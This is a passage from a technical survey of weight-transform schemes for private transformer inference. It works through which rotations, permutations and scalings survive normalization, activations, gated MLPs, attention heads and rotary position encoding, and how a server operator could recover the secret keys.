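| Embedding table | W_embd | W_embd MQ |
| Input weights of a block | W_in | QᵀΓW_in |
| Output weights of a block | W_out | W_out MQ |
| Output layer | W_head | QᵀΓW_head |

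The converted model accepts every rotation, while LayerNorm itself accepted only those that preserve the all-ones direction up to sign. For privacy, though, the 4,095 additional parameters are worth nothing. The centred states have no component along u, so the rotated states have none along uQ, and neither do the uploaded weights:

W_out MQ(uQ)ᵀ = W_out Muᵀ = 0.

A secret inner key on the left of W_out does not change this. The operator can therefore take a single uploaded matrix, solve for the direction it sends to zero, and obtain uQ up to sign. This fixes d − 1 parameters of the key and leaves (d − 1)(d − 2)/2, as many as LayerNorm allowed in the first place.

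Carlini and colleagues used the same missing dimension to tell from a model's outputs whether it uses LayerNorm. They checked that the test did not wrongly detect LayerNorm in Gopher-7B, which uses RMSNorm.

### When normalization follows the addition

The original transformer normalizes after the residual addition, computing LN(X + f(X)). *How Smooth Is Attention?* notes that this post-norm layout is not equivalent to the pre-norm one, which is now more common.

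Folding is awkward in a post-norm model because the normalized state enters the next block, whose input weights can absorb the gain, but also travels along the skip path to the next addition, where there are no weights. The correct sum is norm(x)Γ + f, so under a rotation the server would need QᵀΓQ on the skip path, and the eigenvectors of this matrix reveal the key. Changing the key at each addition does not help. The skip matrix is then Q₀ᵀΓQ₁, and its singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into two rotations and a stretch, reveals the rows of both keys, again up to sign.

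One might instead divide the gain out of the block's output, since

norm(x)Γ + f = (norm(x) + fΓ⁻¹)Γ.

But Γ then comes directly before the next normalization, where it changes the length of the state. Mean subtraction causes a similar problem, because the gain and offset give the normalized state a nonzero mean again, and the skip path has no weights that could remove that mean. The gain also causes the same problem in a model that normalizes a block's output just before adding it to the stream.

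Permutation keys avoid these problems because a reordered gain is still one number per feature, so the server can apply it before the state splits. Yuan and colleagues prove their equivalence theorem for the post-norm layout, then extend it to pre-norm with the same keys. Rotations also work in a post-norm model if its RMSNorm has no gain. The proof by Ashkboos and colleagues uses a forward pass that normalizes after the addition.

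### Keys that stretch

No output key makes RMSNorm work under even a simple stretch. Take A = [2 0; 0 1], which doubles the first feature. It scrambles the state (1, 0) to (2, 0), and RMSNorm maps both to (1.41, 0). A leaves the state (0, 1) unchanged, so an output key that works for both states must be the identity. But RMSNorm maps (1, 1) to itself and its scrambled version, (2, 1), to about (1.26, 0.63), so the identity fails for that state.

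For the general proof, suppose norm(xA) = norm(x)B for every x. Then xA and xB always point in the same direction, which is possible only if B = cA for some positive number c. Without ε, every output of RMSNorm has length √d, so norm(x)B must have that length too. This means c|xA| = |x| for every x, so A is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by 1/c. RMSNorm therefore allows only rotations and an overall change of scale. If ε is present, a key sQ works only if the server also replaces ε with s²ε.

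*Unextractable Protocol Models* still uses general invertible transforms T by giving the normalizer its own matrix, T⁻¹Q₀, where Q₀ is orthogonal. The server multiplies the incoming state xT by this matrix to get xQ₀, which has the same length as x. It then uses that length to normalize xT. Each normalization requires an additional d × d matrix multiplication.

The method is exact, but in private inference it would cancel the benefit of the more general key, because the server has to compute xQ₀, the state under an ordinary rotation, as an intermediate step.

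Any other exact method has the same weakness. If the server can normalize every scrambled state y = xA without help, the operator can run that step on chosen inputs and work out |x| as a function of y, up to a common factor. Since |x|² = y(AᵀA)⁻¹yᵀ, enough inputs determine the matrix (AᵀA)⁻¹ up to scale. Multiplying y by the square root of this matrix undoes the stretching and leaves a rotated copy of x, up to scale. An exact scheme in which the server does the normalization can therefore hide no more than a rotation and an overall scale. This limit doesn't cover AloePri's wider keys, because its normalization is inexact.

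### Repairs that change the preceding layer

So far, the layer before the normalization has changed only by a matrix multiplication. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, allow that layer to change in any way. They want to remove the query matrix W_Q from attention by absorbing it into the stream's basis. The basis change is then W_Q itself, which is rarely a rotation, and it has to pass through LayerNorm.

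For any invertible A, they construct a diagonal matrix D and a function f such that, in row notation,

LN(f(x)) = LN(x)AD

for every x. The outputs of LayerNorm sum to zero, so AD must turn rows that sum to zero into other rows that sum to zero. This determines the diagonal of D up to a common factor: its entries are those of A⁻¹uᵀ. (If one of them is zero, the next gain cannot cancel D, and the repair fails.) Because of ε, the outputs are also always slightly shorter than √d. Karbevski and Mijoski choose the common factor so that AD does not lengthen any row that sums to zero, which keeps the result within the range of LayerNorm. They can then run LayerNorm backwards:

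f(x) = LN⁻¹(LN(x)AD) + h(x)u, with LN⁻¹(z) = z√(dε/(d − |z|²)).

The function h is arbitrary, because LayerNorm discards every multiple of u.

But some part of the model has to compute f. In a block that outputs x + MLP(x), the new MLP would have to produce f(x + MLP(x)) − x, which means normalizing, multiplying, reversing the normalization and subtracting the skip path. Karbevski and Mijoski conclude that a standard MLP with two weight matrices cannot do this exactly.

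They also isolate what makes f nonlinear. Any matrix is a rotation, followed by a stretch along the axes, followed by another rotation. The rotations that preserve the zero-sum rows pass through LayerNorm exactly, so only the stretch matters. If it multiplies the coordinates of a centred state y by σ₁, σ₂ and so on, then f multiplies the stretched state by the additional factor

α(y) = (1 + Δ/(dε))^(−1/2), where Δ is the sum of (1 − σᵢ²)yᵢ².

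This factor equals 1 for every state only if every σᵢ is 1, meaning there is no stretch. Even small departures from 1 matter because ε is so small. For example, suppose there are 4,096 features, ε = 0.00001, half of the σᵢ are 0.99 and the rest are 1. For a state whose entries are all 1 or −1, α is then about 0.03, and it is even smaller for longer states, so f is far from a matrix multiplication.

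Karbevski and Mijoski argue informally that f should be close to linear for random matrices in high dimensions, provided ε is much larger than |y|²/d^(3/2). For the same state, this threshold is about 0.016, or about 1,600 times ε. Their estimate also assumes that the largest σᵢ is close to 1, although the distribution they cite allows values up to 2. It gives no reason to expect that general keys nearly work in existing models. They did not need to convert an existing model for their own purpose, because they trained small models without W_Q from scratch. One with 117 million parameters matched a standard model with 124 million.

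In private inference, the free term h(x)u can serve as a mask. Let Q be a rotation that LayerNorm allows and v a secret row of d numbers. The key A = Q + vᵀu turns x into xQ + (x·v)u, where x·v is the inner product. A is generally not orthogonal, but LayerNorm removes the added multiple of u, so LN(xA) = LN(x)Q exactly. The mask adds d secret numbers to the key, but the operator can remove it by subtracting the mean, as LayerNorm does, which leaves the centred state under Q. The mask therefore hides only each token's mean, which no layer of the model uses.

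## Elementwise activations and gated layers

RMSNorm works under any rotation of the residual stream, but the activation function inside an MLP does not. GeLU, the activation in GPT-2, multiplies each entry t by Φ(t), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Take x = (1, 1) and a rotation by 45°:

Q = [0.71 0.71; −0.71 0.71].

Rotating first gives xQ = (0, 1.41), which GeLU maps to about (0, 1.30). Applying GeLU first gives (0.84, 0.84), which Q rotates to about (0, 1.19).

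GeLU therefore does not commute with Q, but an exact scheme is still possible if some matrix B satisfies GeLU(xQ) = GeLU(x)B for every x. B = 1.095Q works for the single state above, so we need more states to rule out every B. GeLU maps (1, 0) to (0.84, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 0.84), and these outputs add up to (0.84, 0.84), which is the output for (1, 1). Multiplying by B preserves sums, so if B existed, the outputs for the three rotated states would add up in the same way. The first two rotated states are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which GeLU maps to (0.54, 0.54) and (−0.17, 0.54). These outputs add up to (0.37, 1.08), but GeLU maps the third rotated state, (0, 1.41), to (0, 1.30), so no B works.

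### The intertwiner group

The keys A that have a matching B form a group, which Godfrey and colleagues call the intertwiner group of the activation σ. It always includes the permutations, for which B = A.

The input key A also determines the output key B. Applying the condition σ(xA) = σ(x)B to each row x of the identity matrix I gives σ(A) = σ(I)B, where σ acts on each entry. If σ(I) is invertible, as it is for all the activations below, then B = σ(I)⁻¹σ(A). A designer therefore has only one B to test for each A.

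Godfrey and colleagues work out the group for six activations:

| Activation | Allowed keys A | Output key B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Every invertible matrix | A |
| Sigmoid | Permutations | A |
| ReLU | Permutations combined with positive scaling of each entry | A |
| Leaky ReLU | The same as for ReLU | A |
| Gaussian, e^(−t²/2) | Permutations combined with sign changes | A with its minus signs removed |
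| Power, t^k with k ≥ 2 | Permutations combined with nonzero scaling of each entry | Each entry of A raised to the power k |

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. Of these activations, only the identity allows a key that mixes two entries.

### Why a key cannot mix hidden units

For a smooth activation, the proof needs only second derivatives. Let a_ij and b_ij be the entries of A and B. The j-th entry of the condition is

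σ(x₁a₁ⱼ + x₂a₂ⱼ + …) = b₁ⱼσ(x₁) + b₂ⱼσ(x₂) + …

Each term on the right depends on a single entry of x. Differentiating the right side with respect to x_i and then with respect to a different entry x_k therefore gives zero. The same operation on the left gives

a_ij a_kj σ″((xA)ⱼ).

If a_ij and a_kj are both nonzero, σ″ must be zero everywhere, because (xA)ⱼ can take any value, and so σ is a straight line. If σ is smooth but not a straight line, each column of A therefore has at most one nonzero entry. Since A is invertible, each column has exactly one, and each is in a different row. So A = DP, where D is diagonal and P is a permutation.

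The 45° rotation fails this test. GeLU's second derivative at x = 0 is about 0.80, and both entries in the second column of Q are 0.71, so the mixed derivative there is about 0.40 instead of zero.

ReLU needs a different argument, because its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. Godfrey and colleagues use first derivatives, which also cover activations with a finite number of kinks. Differentiating the condition with respect to x_i gives

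a_ij σ′((xA)ⱼ) = b_ij σ′(x_i).

We choose i so that a_ij is nonzero and fix x_i at a point where σ′ is not zero, which makes the right side constant. If a second entry a_kj in the same column were nonzero, varying x_k would make (xA)ⱼ take every real value. For ReLU, the slope on the left would then switch between 0 and 1 while the right side stayed the same.

### Which activations allow rescaling

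Because A can only permute and scale, we can consider each hidden unit (one entry of the MLP's intermediate state) separately. A scaling factor λ works if there is some μ such that σ(λt) = μσ(t) for every number t.

ReLU allows every positive λ, since max(0, λt) = λ·max(0, t). It allows no negative λ, because at t = −1 max(0, λt) equals |λ|, while μ·max(0, t) is zero for any μ.

GeLU allows only λ = 1. Suppose GeLU(λt) = μGeLU(t) for every t. Dividing both sides by λt gives

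Φ(λt) = cΦ(t), with c = μ/λ,

for every t except zero. As t approaches zero, Φ(λt) and Φ(t) both approach ½, so c = 1. But Φ is strictly increasing, so Φ(λt) = Φ(t) means that λt = t.

SiLU, the activation in LLaMA models, is missing from Godfrey and colleagues' table, but the same proof covers it. SiLU multiplies t by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which is also strictly increasing and equal to ½ at zero. GeLU and SiLU therefore have the smallest possible intertwiner group, which contains only the permutations. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), a study of how optimizers respond to weight changes that preserve a transformer's function, likewise excludes the rescaling of GeLU layers from its list of exact symmetries.

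Rescaling GeLU units introduces errors, even though GeLU is close to ReLU for large inputs. Godfrey and colleagues estimate the root-mean-square difference between GeLU(λX) and λGeLU(X) for a standard normal X. For large λ, the difference grows almost linearly with slope 0.127 and is about a fifth of the typical size of λGeLU(X). Even at λ = 1.1, it is about 2.5% of that size, and a scheme that rescaled GeLU units would add this kind of error in every block.

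### Do trained networks follow the theory?

Godfrey and colleagues tested the prediction on a five-layer convolutional network with ReLU activations and no residual connections. They left out batch normalization to stay close to the theory. They trained the network for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and it reached about 87% accuracy.

They then chose one layer and multiplied its weights and biases by a matrix A that acted on the channels just before the activation. In one condition, A was a random permutation combined with random positive scaling factors, which put it in ReLU's intertwiner group. In the other, A was a random orthogonal matrix. They froze the network up to and including that layer, trained the later layers for another 50 epochs, and measured the drop in accuracy, which they called the rotation penalty. They ran ten independent trials.

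The penalty was significantly smaller for matrices from the intertwiner group. The theory predicts this, since the next layer can undo a permutation and a scaling exactly, but no linear change to that layer can undo a rotation for every input. Private inference has stricter requirements than this test, because the later layers here had 50 epochs to adapt in any way that helped, whereas a client who uploads conjugated weights needs the right answer without retraining.

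In another experiment, they used a trained layer to connect the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another. When the connecting layer could be any linear map, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When it could only permute and scale channels, the loss in accuracy was less than ten percentage points at all but one of the ReLU layers. The intertwiner group therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the difference between two separately trained networks.

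Vision transformers gave a different result. Godfrey and colleagues connected separately trained models after each block, where the state is the residual stream and no activation function has just acted on it. Connections that could only permute and scale performed badly, as the researchers had expected. The residual streams of separately trained models apparently do not contain the same individual features in a different order.

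A further comparison points the same way. In an image model with ReLU on its residual outputs, rotating the features reduced the number of units that matched a recognizable visual concept. In a version without that ReLU, rotation caused no such drop. (The version without ReLU had far fewer recognizable units to begin with, so there was less to lose.)

### Gated MLPs

In SwiGLU, the most common gated MLP, two matrices read the normalized state N. The gate branch computes G = NW_gate, the up branch computes V = NW_up, and the MLP returns

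(SiLU(G) ∘ V)W_down,

where ∘ again multiplies entry by entry.

Suppose that the gate branch arrives under a key A, the up branch under a key C, and their product leaves under a key B. For one token, with rows g and v, the condition is

SiLU(gA) ∘ (vC) = (SiLU(g) ∘ v)B for every g and v.

To see which keys satisfy it, let v be zero except for a 1 in position i. The j-th entry then becomes

c_ij SiLU((gA)ⱼ) = b_ij SiLU(g_i).

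C is invertible, so for each j some c_ij is nonzero. For that i, the right side depends only on g_i, so (gA)ⱼ must be a multiple of g_i. SiLU allows no rescaling, which makes the multiple 1 and gives b_ij = c_ij. No other entry in column j of C can be nonzero, because (gA)ⱼ would then also have to equal a different entry of g. The complete solution is

A = P, C = B = HP,

where P is a permutation and H is any diagonal matrix without zeros on its diagonal. Both branches must therefore use the same permutation. The up branch may also have its own scaling factor for each hidden unit, which the client cancels by replacing W_down with PᵀH⁻¹W_down.

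If g = (1, 2) and v = (3, −1), then SiLU(g) is about (0.73, 1.76), so the correct product is about (2.19, −1.76). Suppose P swaps the two units and H multiplies the first by 2 and the second by −0.5. The server receives gP = (2, 1) and vHP = (0.5, 6), and computes (0.88, 4.39). Swapping back gives (4.39, 0.88), and dividing by 2 and −0.5 restores (2.19, −1.76).

The scaling factors may be negative because no activation acts on the up branch. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes this scaling, for positive factors, as a symmetry of SwiGLU. It explains that the gate cannot be scaled the same way because multiplying SiLU's input by a factor does not multiply its output by that factor. If the gate used ReLU, the client could also scale the gate by positive factors.

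Schemes differ in how much of this freedom they use. ConjFormer (Yukhimchuk et al.) applies one permutation to both branches and no scaling. AloePri (Lin et al.) adds a random scaling to the up branch and reverses it in the down projection. The scaling disguises the sizes of the values in the up branch and in the product, but not in the gate.

### An error in STIP's printed rule

The rule that Yuan and colleagues print for SwiGLU does not meet this condition. With π as the key on the stream and π₃ as the inner permutation, they replace the weights as follows:

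W_gate → πᵀW_gate, W_up → πᵀW_upπ₃, W_down → π₃ᵀW_downπ.

The inner permutation reorders the up branch but not the gate, so the server multiplies each gate value by the wrong up value. With the numbers from the example and a π₃ that swaps the two units, the server computes (0.73, 1.76) ∘ (−1, 3) = (−0.73, 5.28). Undoing the swap gives (5.28, −0.73) instead of (2.19, −1.76).

The proof in their appendix has the same mistake. It writes the factors of the gated product side by side, without a sign for entrywise multiplication, and then cancels π₃π₃ᵀ as if all the products were ordinary matrix products. But for two tables of numbers K and L,

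(K ∘ Lπ₃)π₃ᵀ = Kπ₃ᵀ ∘ L,

which generally differs from K ∘ L. The permutation has moved to the other factor instead of disappearing.

Using πᵀW_gateπ₃ for the gate fixes this. Leaving π₃ out of all three matrices would also give correct answers, but the server would see the hidden units in their original order.

The mistake is probably only in the paper. Yuan and colleagues tested STIP on three sizes of LLaMA2 and on Mixtral, all of which use SwiGLU. On 10,000 samples per model, the top prediction always matched the original model's. The printed rule would have scrambled every MLP, so the software they tested must have paired the branches correctly.

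### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A router matrix W_r, with one column per expert, gives each token a score for every expert. The server runs the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted according to the scores.

Each expert can have its own inner permutation and, if it is gated, its own scaling factors. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* points out that rescaling inside an expert leaves the model's function unchanged whichever experts the router selects. But all experts must read and write under the stream's key U, because the layer adds their outputs.

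The client can also permute the experts. If it replaces W_r with U⁻¹W_rΠ and stores the experts in the new order, the server might see the scores (0.2, 1.5, 0.9) as (1.5, 0.9, 0.2). The two highest scores still belong to the same two experts, and each expert gets the same weight. A key that mixed the scores, rather than only reordering them, could change which one is largest.

In STIP, Yuan and colleagues change only the input side of the router, so the experts stay in their original order, whereas AloePri shuffles them. Shuffling adds little protection against guessing when there are few experts. Mixtral's eight experts, for example, can be ordered in only 40,320 ways.

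AloePri also scales each expert's router vector to the same length before shuffling. This presumably prevents the operator from recognizing experts by the lengths of their vectors, but it makes the router inexact. Suppose two experts have router vectors (3, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A token with state (1, 1) scores 3 for the first and 1.4 for the second. After both vectors are scaled to length 1, the scores are 1 and 1.4, so the second expert now ranks higher. The loss of accuracy seems limited in practice. On DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, Lin and colleagues report losses of 0 to 3.5% from all of AloePri's approximations together.

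### A rotated stream around a permuted MLP

GeLU's intolerance of rotations does not prevent the client from rotating the residual stream, because, as in a ReLU MLP, the first matrix removes the rotation before the activation acts. With U as the stream's key, the activation restricts only the inner key:

| MLP | Weights that read the stream | Weights that write to it |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU or SiLU, no gate | U⁻¹W₁P | PᵀW₂U |
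| ReLU, no gate | U⁻¹W₁DP, with D positive | PᵀD⁻¹W₂U |
| SwiGLU | U⁻¹W_gateP and U⁻¹W_upHP | PᵀH⁻¹W_downU |

Unlike U, the inner permutation can change freely from block to block, because nothing outside the MLP depends on it. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025), which uses these symmetries to merge separately trained models, makes the same observation about the MLPs of different blocks. So an operator who discovers one block's inner permutation does not automatically know the others.

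Within a block, however, the server has the exact value of every hidden unit of a GeLU MLP, and only the order of the units is secret. What an operator can learn from these values is a separate question. The intertwiner condition must hold for every possible input to σ, but W₁ often maps d features to about 4d hidden units, so the inputs that actually occur fill only a small part of the space. A key that mixes units might work on that part.

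At least in a GeLU or SiLU MLP without biases in which no two hidden units have parallel weight vectors, the key can only reorder the hidden units. Let z be one token's row of N and w_i the weight vector of unit i, which computes σ(z·w_i). A key A gives the server units with weight vectors w̃ⱼ, the columns of W₁A, and decoding requires each σ(z·w̃ⱼ) to be a weighted sum of the original σ(z·w_i). Along a line z = tv through the origin, these functions become σ(c̃t) and σ(c_i t), where c̃ = v·w̃ⱼ and c_i = v·w_i. If w̃ⱼ is not parallel to any w_i, we can choose v so that all these constants are nonzero and differ in absolute value. The power series of GeLU and SiLU have infinitely many nonzero terms, which then cannot all match. So w̃ⱼ must be parallel to some w_i, and since these activations allow no rescaling, it must equal w_i.

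Changing the server's program opens another possibility. Both activations satisfy σ(t) − σ(−t) = t, so in an MLP without a gate the client could secretly reverse the sign of some hidden units. The server would compute σ(−t) for those units and add the missing linear terms with one extra d × d matrix,

M = U⁻¹(Σ w_iᵀr_i)U,

where the sum runs over the reversed units and r_i is the row of W₂ for unit i. But M would give the signs away. The operator has both weight vectors of every unit under the key U and can multiply them together, which gives ±U⁻¹w_iᵀr_iU for each unit. Finding which of these products add up to M, apart from the overall minus sign, is a system of d² linear equations in about 4d unknowns. For d = 4,096, that is nearly 17 million equations for 16,384 unknowns, so in general the operator can solve for every reversed sign.

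## Attention heads and rotary position encoding

An MLP's activation function acts directly on the hidden units, so an exact inner key can do little more than reorder them. Attention gives the client a much wider choice of secret matrices. Its nonlinear step, the softmax, acts on inner products of queries and keys, and a secret matrix can cancel inside an inner product before the softmax.

### One head

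For a single head, let Q = NW_Q and K = NW_K be the queries and attention keys, and call their inner products QKᵀ the scores. If the client multiplies W_Q by any invertible matrix A and W_K by A⁻ᵀ, the transpose of A's inverse, the scores stay the same:

(QA)(KA⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = QAA⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ.

For example, the query (1, 2) and the attention key (3, 1) have the score 5. If A = [1 1; 0 1], then A⁻ᵀ = [1 0; −1 1], and the server gets (1, 2)A = (1, 3) and (3, 1)A⁻ᵀ = (2, 1), whose inner product is also 5. If the layer has biases, the query bias must also be multiplied by A and the key bias by A⁻ᵀ (*Architecture Before the Formula*, 2026).

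The value weights W_V can also be multiplied by any invertible matrix B, chosen independently of A, because multiplying W_O by B⁻¹ cancels it.

STIP uses permutations for A and B, and ConjFormer uses rotations. For both kinds of matrix, A⁻ᵀ = A, so queries and attention keys get the same matrix.

### Several heads

A layer with 4,096 features typically has 32 heads of size 128, each with its own softmax. The output of the layer is the sum of the heads' outputs,

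S₁NW_V,₁W_O,₁ + S₂NW_V,₂W_O,₂ + …

The attention output is a sum over heads, and the order of a sum doesn't matter, so the client can reorder the heads by moving each head's columns in W_Q, W_K and W_V together with its rows in W_O.

The client cannot move even one feature from one head to another. Take two heads of size 2, with the query (1, 2 | 3, 1) and the attention key (1, 1 | 1, 2), where the bar separates the heads. The scores are 3 and 5. Swapping the second and third features in both rows gives (1, 3 | 2, 1) and (1, 1 | 1, 2), and the scores become 4 and 4. Value columns cannot move between heads either, because they would be averaged with the wrong softmax weights.

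The inner product over all four features is 8 before and after the swap. The proof by Yuan and colleagues treats attention as one such inner product over the full width, so it seems to allow any permutation of the d columns. But in a model with several heads, a random permutation of all d columns would give wrong answers.

### A complete list

Two theorems show that, under mild conditions, a standard attention layer has no other exact keys. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo et al., 2025) characterizes when two sets of weights define the same multi-head attention function. Each head depends on its weights only through two products, W_QW_Kᵀ for the scores and W_VW_O for the output. The paper first proves that heads whose score products are all different are independent, meaning that if their outputs add up to zero for every input of every length, then every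 output product is zero.

Suppose two layers compute the same function. Subtracting one from the other gives a sum of heads that is always zero. A head whose score product had no match in the other layer would need a zero output product, so every head has a match. Matching heads also have equal output products.

The rest is linear algebra. If W_Q′W_K′ᵀ = W_QW_Kᵀ and both sides have rank equal to the head size, then the columns of W_Q′ and W_Q span the same space. Hence W_Q′ = W_QA for some invertible A, and cancelling W_Q leaves W_K′ = W_KA⁻ᵀ. The same argument gives B for the values. The theorem therefore has three conditions:

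- No head is larger than the stream.
- Both products of each head have the highest rank that the head size allows.
- Within a layer, no two heads have the same score product.

Without the last condition, two heads could have the same score product. They would then always have the same softmax weights, so they would act as one head with a wider value table, and a key could mix their values freely.

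Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, proved the corresponding maximality theorem. For h heads with query size d_k and value size d_v, the group of weight changes that preserve the function is exactly

(GL(d_k)^h × GL(d_v)^h) ⋊ S_h,

where GL(k) is the group of invertible k × k matrices and S_h contains the reorderings of the heads. Their conditions are that the projection matrices have full column rank and that the layer has a property they call head-wise attention controllability. The proof shows that any such change must preserve the attention weights up to the order of the heads, and that the query-key and value-output changes are independent of each other.

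Wang and Wang count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. A model of that size usually has 12 layers with 12 heads of size 64, which gives 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648. In their tests on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, changes from the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, and changes outside it produced large errors. For a whole model they take the product of the layers' groups, which counts only changes local to one layer. Rotations of the residual stream change all layers at once and are additional to this count.

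Both theorems also cover scrambled inputs, although they compare layers that receive the same input. If the server's layer turns NU into the correct output times U, then a layer with weights UW_Q′, UW_K′, UW_V′ and W_O′U⁻¹ computes the original function. UW_Q′ must therefore equal W_QA for one of the heads, so the client uploaded U⁻¹W_QA.

### Grouped queries

Many recent models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one attention key head and one value head. All query heads in a group g must then use the same A, because the shared key matrix can carry only one A⁻ᵀ. They must also share B, as *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for storing weights at low precision, notes for the case of rotations. The weights become:

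| Part of the layer | Uploaded weights |
|---|---|
| Query head i in group g | U⁻¹W_Q,iA_g |
| Attention key head g | U⁻¹W_K,gA_g⁻ᵀ |
| Value head g | U⁻¹W_V,gB_g |
| Output rows of query head i | B_g⁻¹W_O,iU |

The client can reorder whole groups and reorder the query heads within each group. With 32 query heads in 8 groups, this allows 8! × (4!)⁸ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ arrangements, compared with 32! ≈ 3 × 10³⁵ for 32 independent heads. Lin and colleagues draw one permutation of the groups and one permutation within groups. If every group uses the same inner permutation, only 8! × 4! = 967,680 arrangements remain.

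### Rotary position encoding

Apart from the mask, attention as described so far ignores word order, so models have to add information about position. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each embedding, which the client can do before scrambling. Other models add to each score a number that depends on the distance between the two tokens. Yukhimchuk and colleagues point out that this also works with secret rotations, because the rotations do not change the scores.

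Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which LLaMA and Qwen models use, is different. It divides the features of each query and attention key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the standard form, which *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) gives, pair i turns by

φᵢ = 10000^(−2(i−1)/d_k)

radians per token. With a head size of 128, the first of the 64 pairs turns by one radian per token, while the last needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn.

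Let R_m be the block-diagonal matrix that rotates all the pairs for position m. The score of a query at position m with an attention key at position n is

(qR_m)(kR_n)ᵀ = qR_(m−n)kᵀ,

so position enters only through the distance m − n. If q and k are both (1, 0) in the first pair and zero elsewhere, for instance, their score is the cosine of the distance: 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and −0.99 at distance 3.

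### What commutes with RoPE

RoPE comes between the weight matrices and the inner product, and it has no trained weights that could absorb a secret matrix. Suppose the client multiplies W_Q by A and W_K by C. The scores are correct for all queries and attention keys only if

AR_tCᵀ = R_t

for every distance t. At t = 0 this gives ACᵀ = I, so C = A⁻ᵀ as before. The condition then becomes AR_t = R_tA, meaning that A must commute with every position rotation.

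To find these matrices, divide A into 2 × 2 blocks, where A_jk connects pair j to pair k. Let R(φ) be the rotation of one pair by the angle φ. At distance 1 the condition is

A_jkR(φ_k) = R(φ_j)A_jk.

A matrix that commutes with a rotation also commutes with its inverse, so the same equation holds with both angles negated. Since R(φ) + R(−φ) = 2cos(φ)I, adding the two equations gives

(cos φ_k − cos φ_j)A_jk = 0.

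The frequencies are all different and lie between 0 and 1 radian, so their cosines are all different too. Every block of A with j ≠ k is therefore zero, and A cannot mix pairs.

A diagonal block only has to commute with R(φ_j). Because R(φ) = cos(φ)I + sin(φ)J with J = [0 1; −1 0], it is enough that the block commutes with J. Multiplying out both products shows that the block must have the form

[a b; −b a],

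which is a rotation combined with a positive scale. If A turns a query pair by the angle α and stretches it by s, then A⁻ᵀ turns the attention key pair by the same α and stretches it by 1/s.

*Equivariant non-linear maps for neural networks on homogeneous spaces* (2025) treats each pair of coordinates as one complex number, and RoPE shifts that number's phase. Multiplying it by another complex number changes its phase and length. This can happen before or after RoPE with the same result, because the order of complex multiplications doesn't matter.

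Each pair thus has one secret angle and one secret scale. For a head size of 128, the query-key freedom falls from 128² = 16,384 dimensions to 128. If A must be orthogonal, it falls from 8,128 to 64. *GaugeQuant* does not use the query-key freedom because so few parameters are of little use to it. The value-output freedom keeps all 16,384 dimensions because RoPE does not rotate the values.

Wang and Wang give the same smaller group for RoPE models. *Power law graph attention* (2026) notes that the underlying mathematics is classical and that earlier studies of rotary attention used it.

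Repeated frequencies allow more transformations of the queries and keys. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that if m pairs share a frequency, any invertible m × m complex matrix can mix them, which gives 2m² real dimensions of freedom instead of 2m. Features that RoPE leaves unrotated are even less restricted, because any invertible real matrix can mix them. If a model rotated only 32 of the 128 features in a head, the query-key freedom would have 32 + 96² = 9,248 dimensions. The latent attention in DeepSeek's models also separates rotated from unrotated features, and Lin and colleagues use an additional set of invertible matrices for it.

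### Permutations inside a head

With distinct frequencies, the only permutation of the form above is the identity. Such a permutation cannot move features between pairs, because the off-diagonal blocks are zero. It also cannot swap the two features in a pair, because [0 1; 1 0] does not have the form [a b; −b a].

Swapping the two features of a pair makes RoPE rotate the pair in the wrong direction. For example, suppose the query is (1, 0), the attention key is (0, 1), and they are at a distance where RoPE rotates the query by 90°. The query becomes (0, 1), and the score is 1. After the swap, the query is (0, 1) and the attention key is (1, 0). The server rotates the query to (−1, 0), so the score is −1.

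The client could repair this by changing the server's frequency table. It would reorder the table to match the reordered pairs and negate the frequency of each pair whose features it swapped. The answers would then be correct, but the original frequencies are public and all different, so the operator can compare the two tables to find where each pair went and which pairs had their features swapped.

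Changing the server's program to allow an arbitrary A would hide nothing more. The server would replace R_t by A⁻¹R_tA, and the operator can then solve for a matrix A′ with A′⁻¹R₁A′ = A⁻¹R₁A. Then AA′⁻¹ commutes with R₁, so A = CA′, where C commutes with RoPE. The operator can multiply every scrambled query by A′⁻¹ to obtain qC. Only the angles and scales in C stay secret, and the client could have used those without changing the program.

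### STIP and ConjFormer

Yuan and colleagues present STIP as compatible with LLaMA models and give new rules for RMSNorm and SwiGLU, but none for RoPE. RoPE does not satisfy their general rule for a step without weights, f(Xπ) = f(X)π, for any permutation π of the features in a head. A random inner permutation of queries and attention keys would change almost every score between tokens at different positions.

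Yet in their tests STIP matched the original top predictions of LLaMA2 and Mixtral, which both use RoPE. The software they tested must therefore have either left these features in order or permuted the frequency table as well. It more likely left them in order, since they write that the server's program does not change. In that case, the uploaded query matrix is πᵀW_Q, the original W_Q with its rows reordered. Anyone with a close enough copy of W_Q, such as the one in the open model the developer started from, could match the rows and recover π, the secret permutation of the residual stream.

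Yukhimchuk and colleagues state that ConjFormer supports RoPE only with a restricted rotation. By the derivation above, an exact version has only one angle per pair for the queries and attention keys. This restriction does not affect the rotation of the stream or the key on the values.

### Schemes that protect the cache

A text generator caches the attention keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2026) study an operator who can read this cache and has the original model's weights, but cannot see the computation. They recovered the input from unprotected caches of several open models with nearly perfect accuracy.

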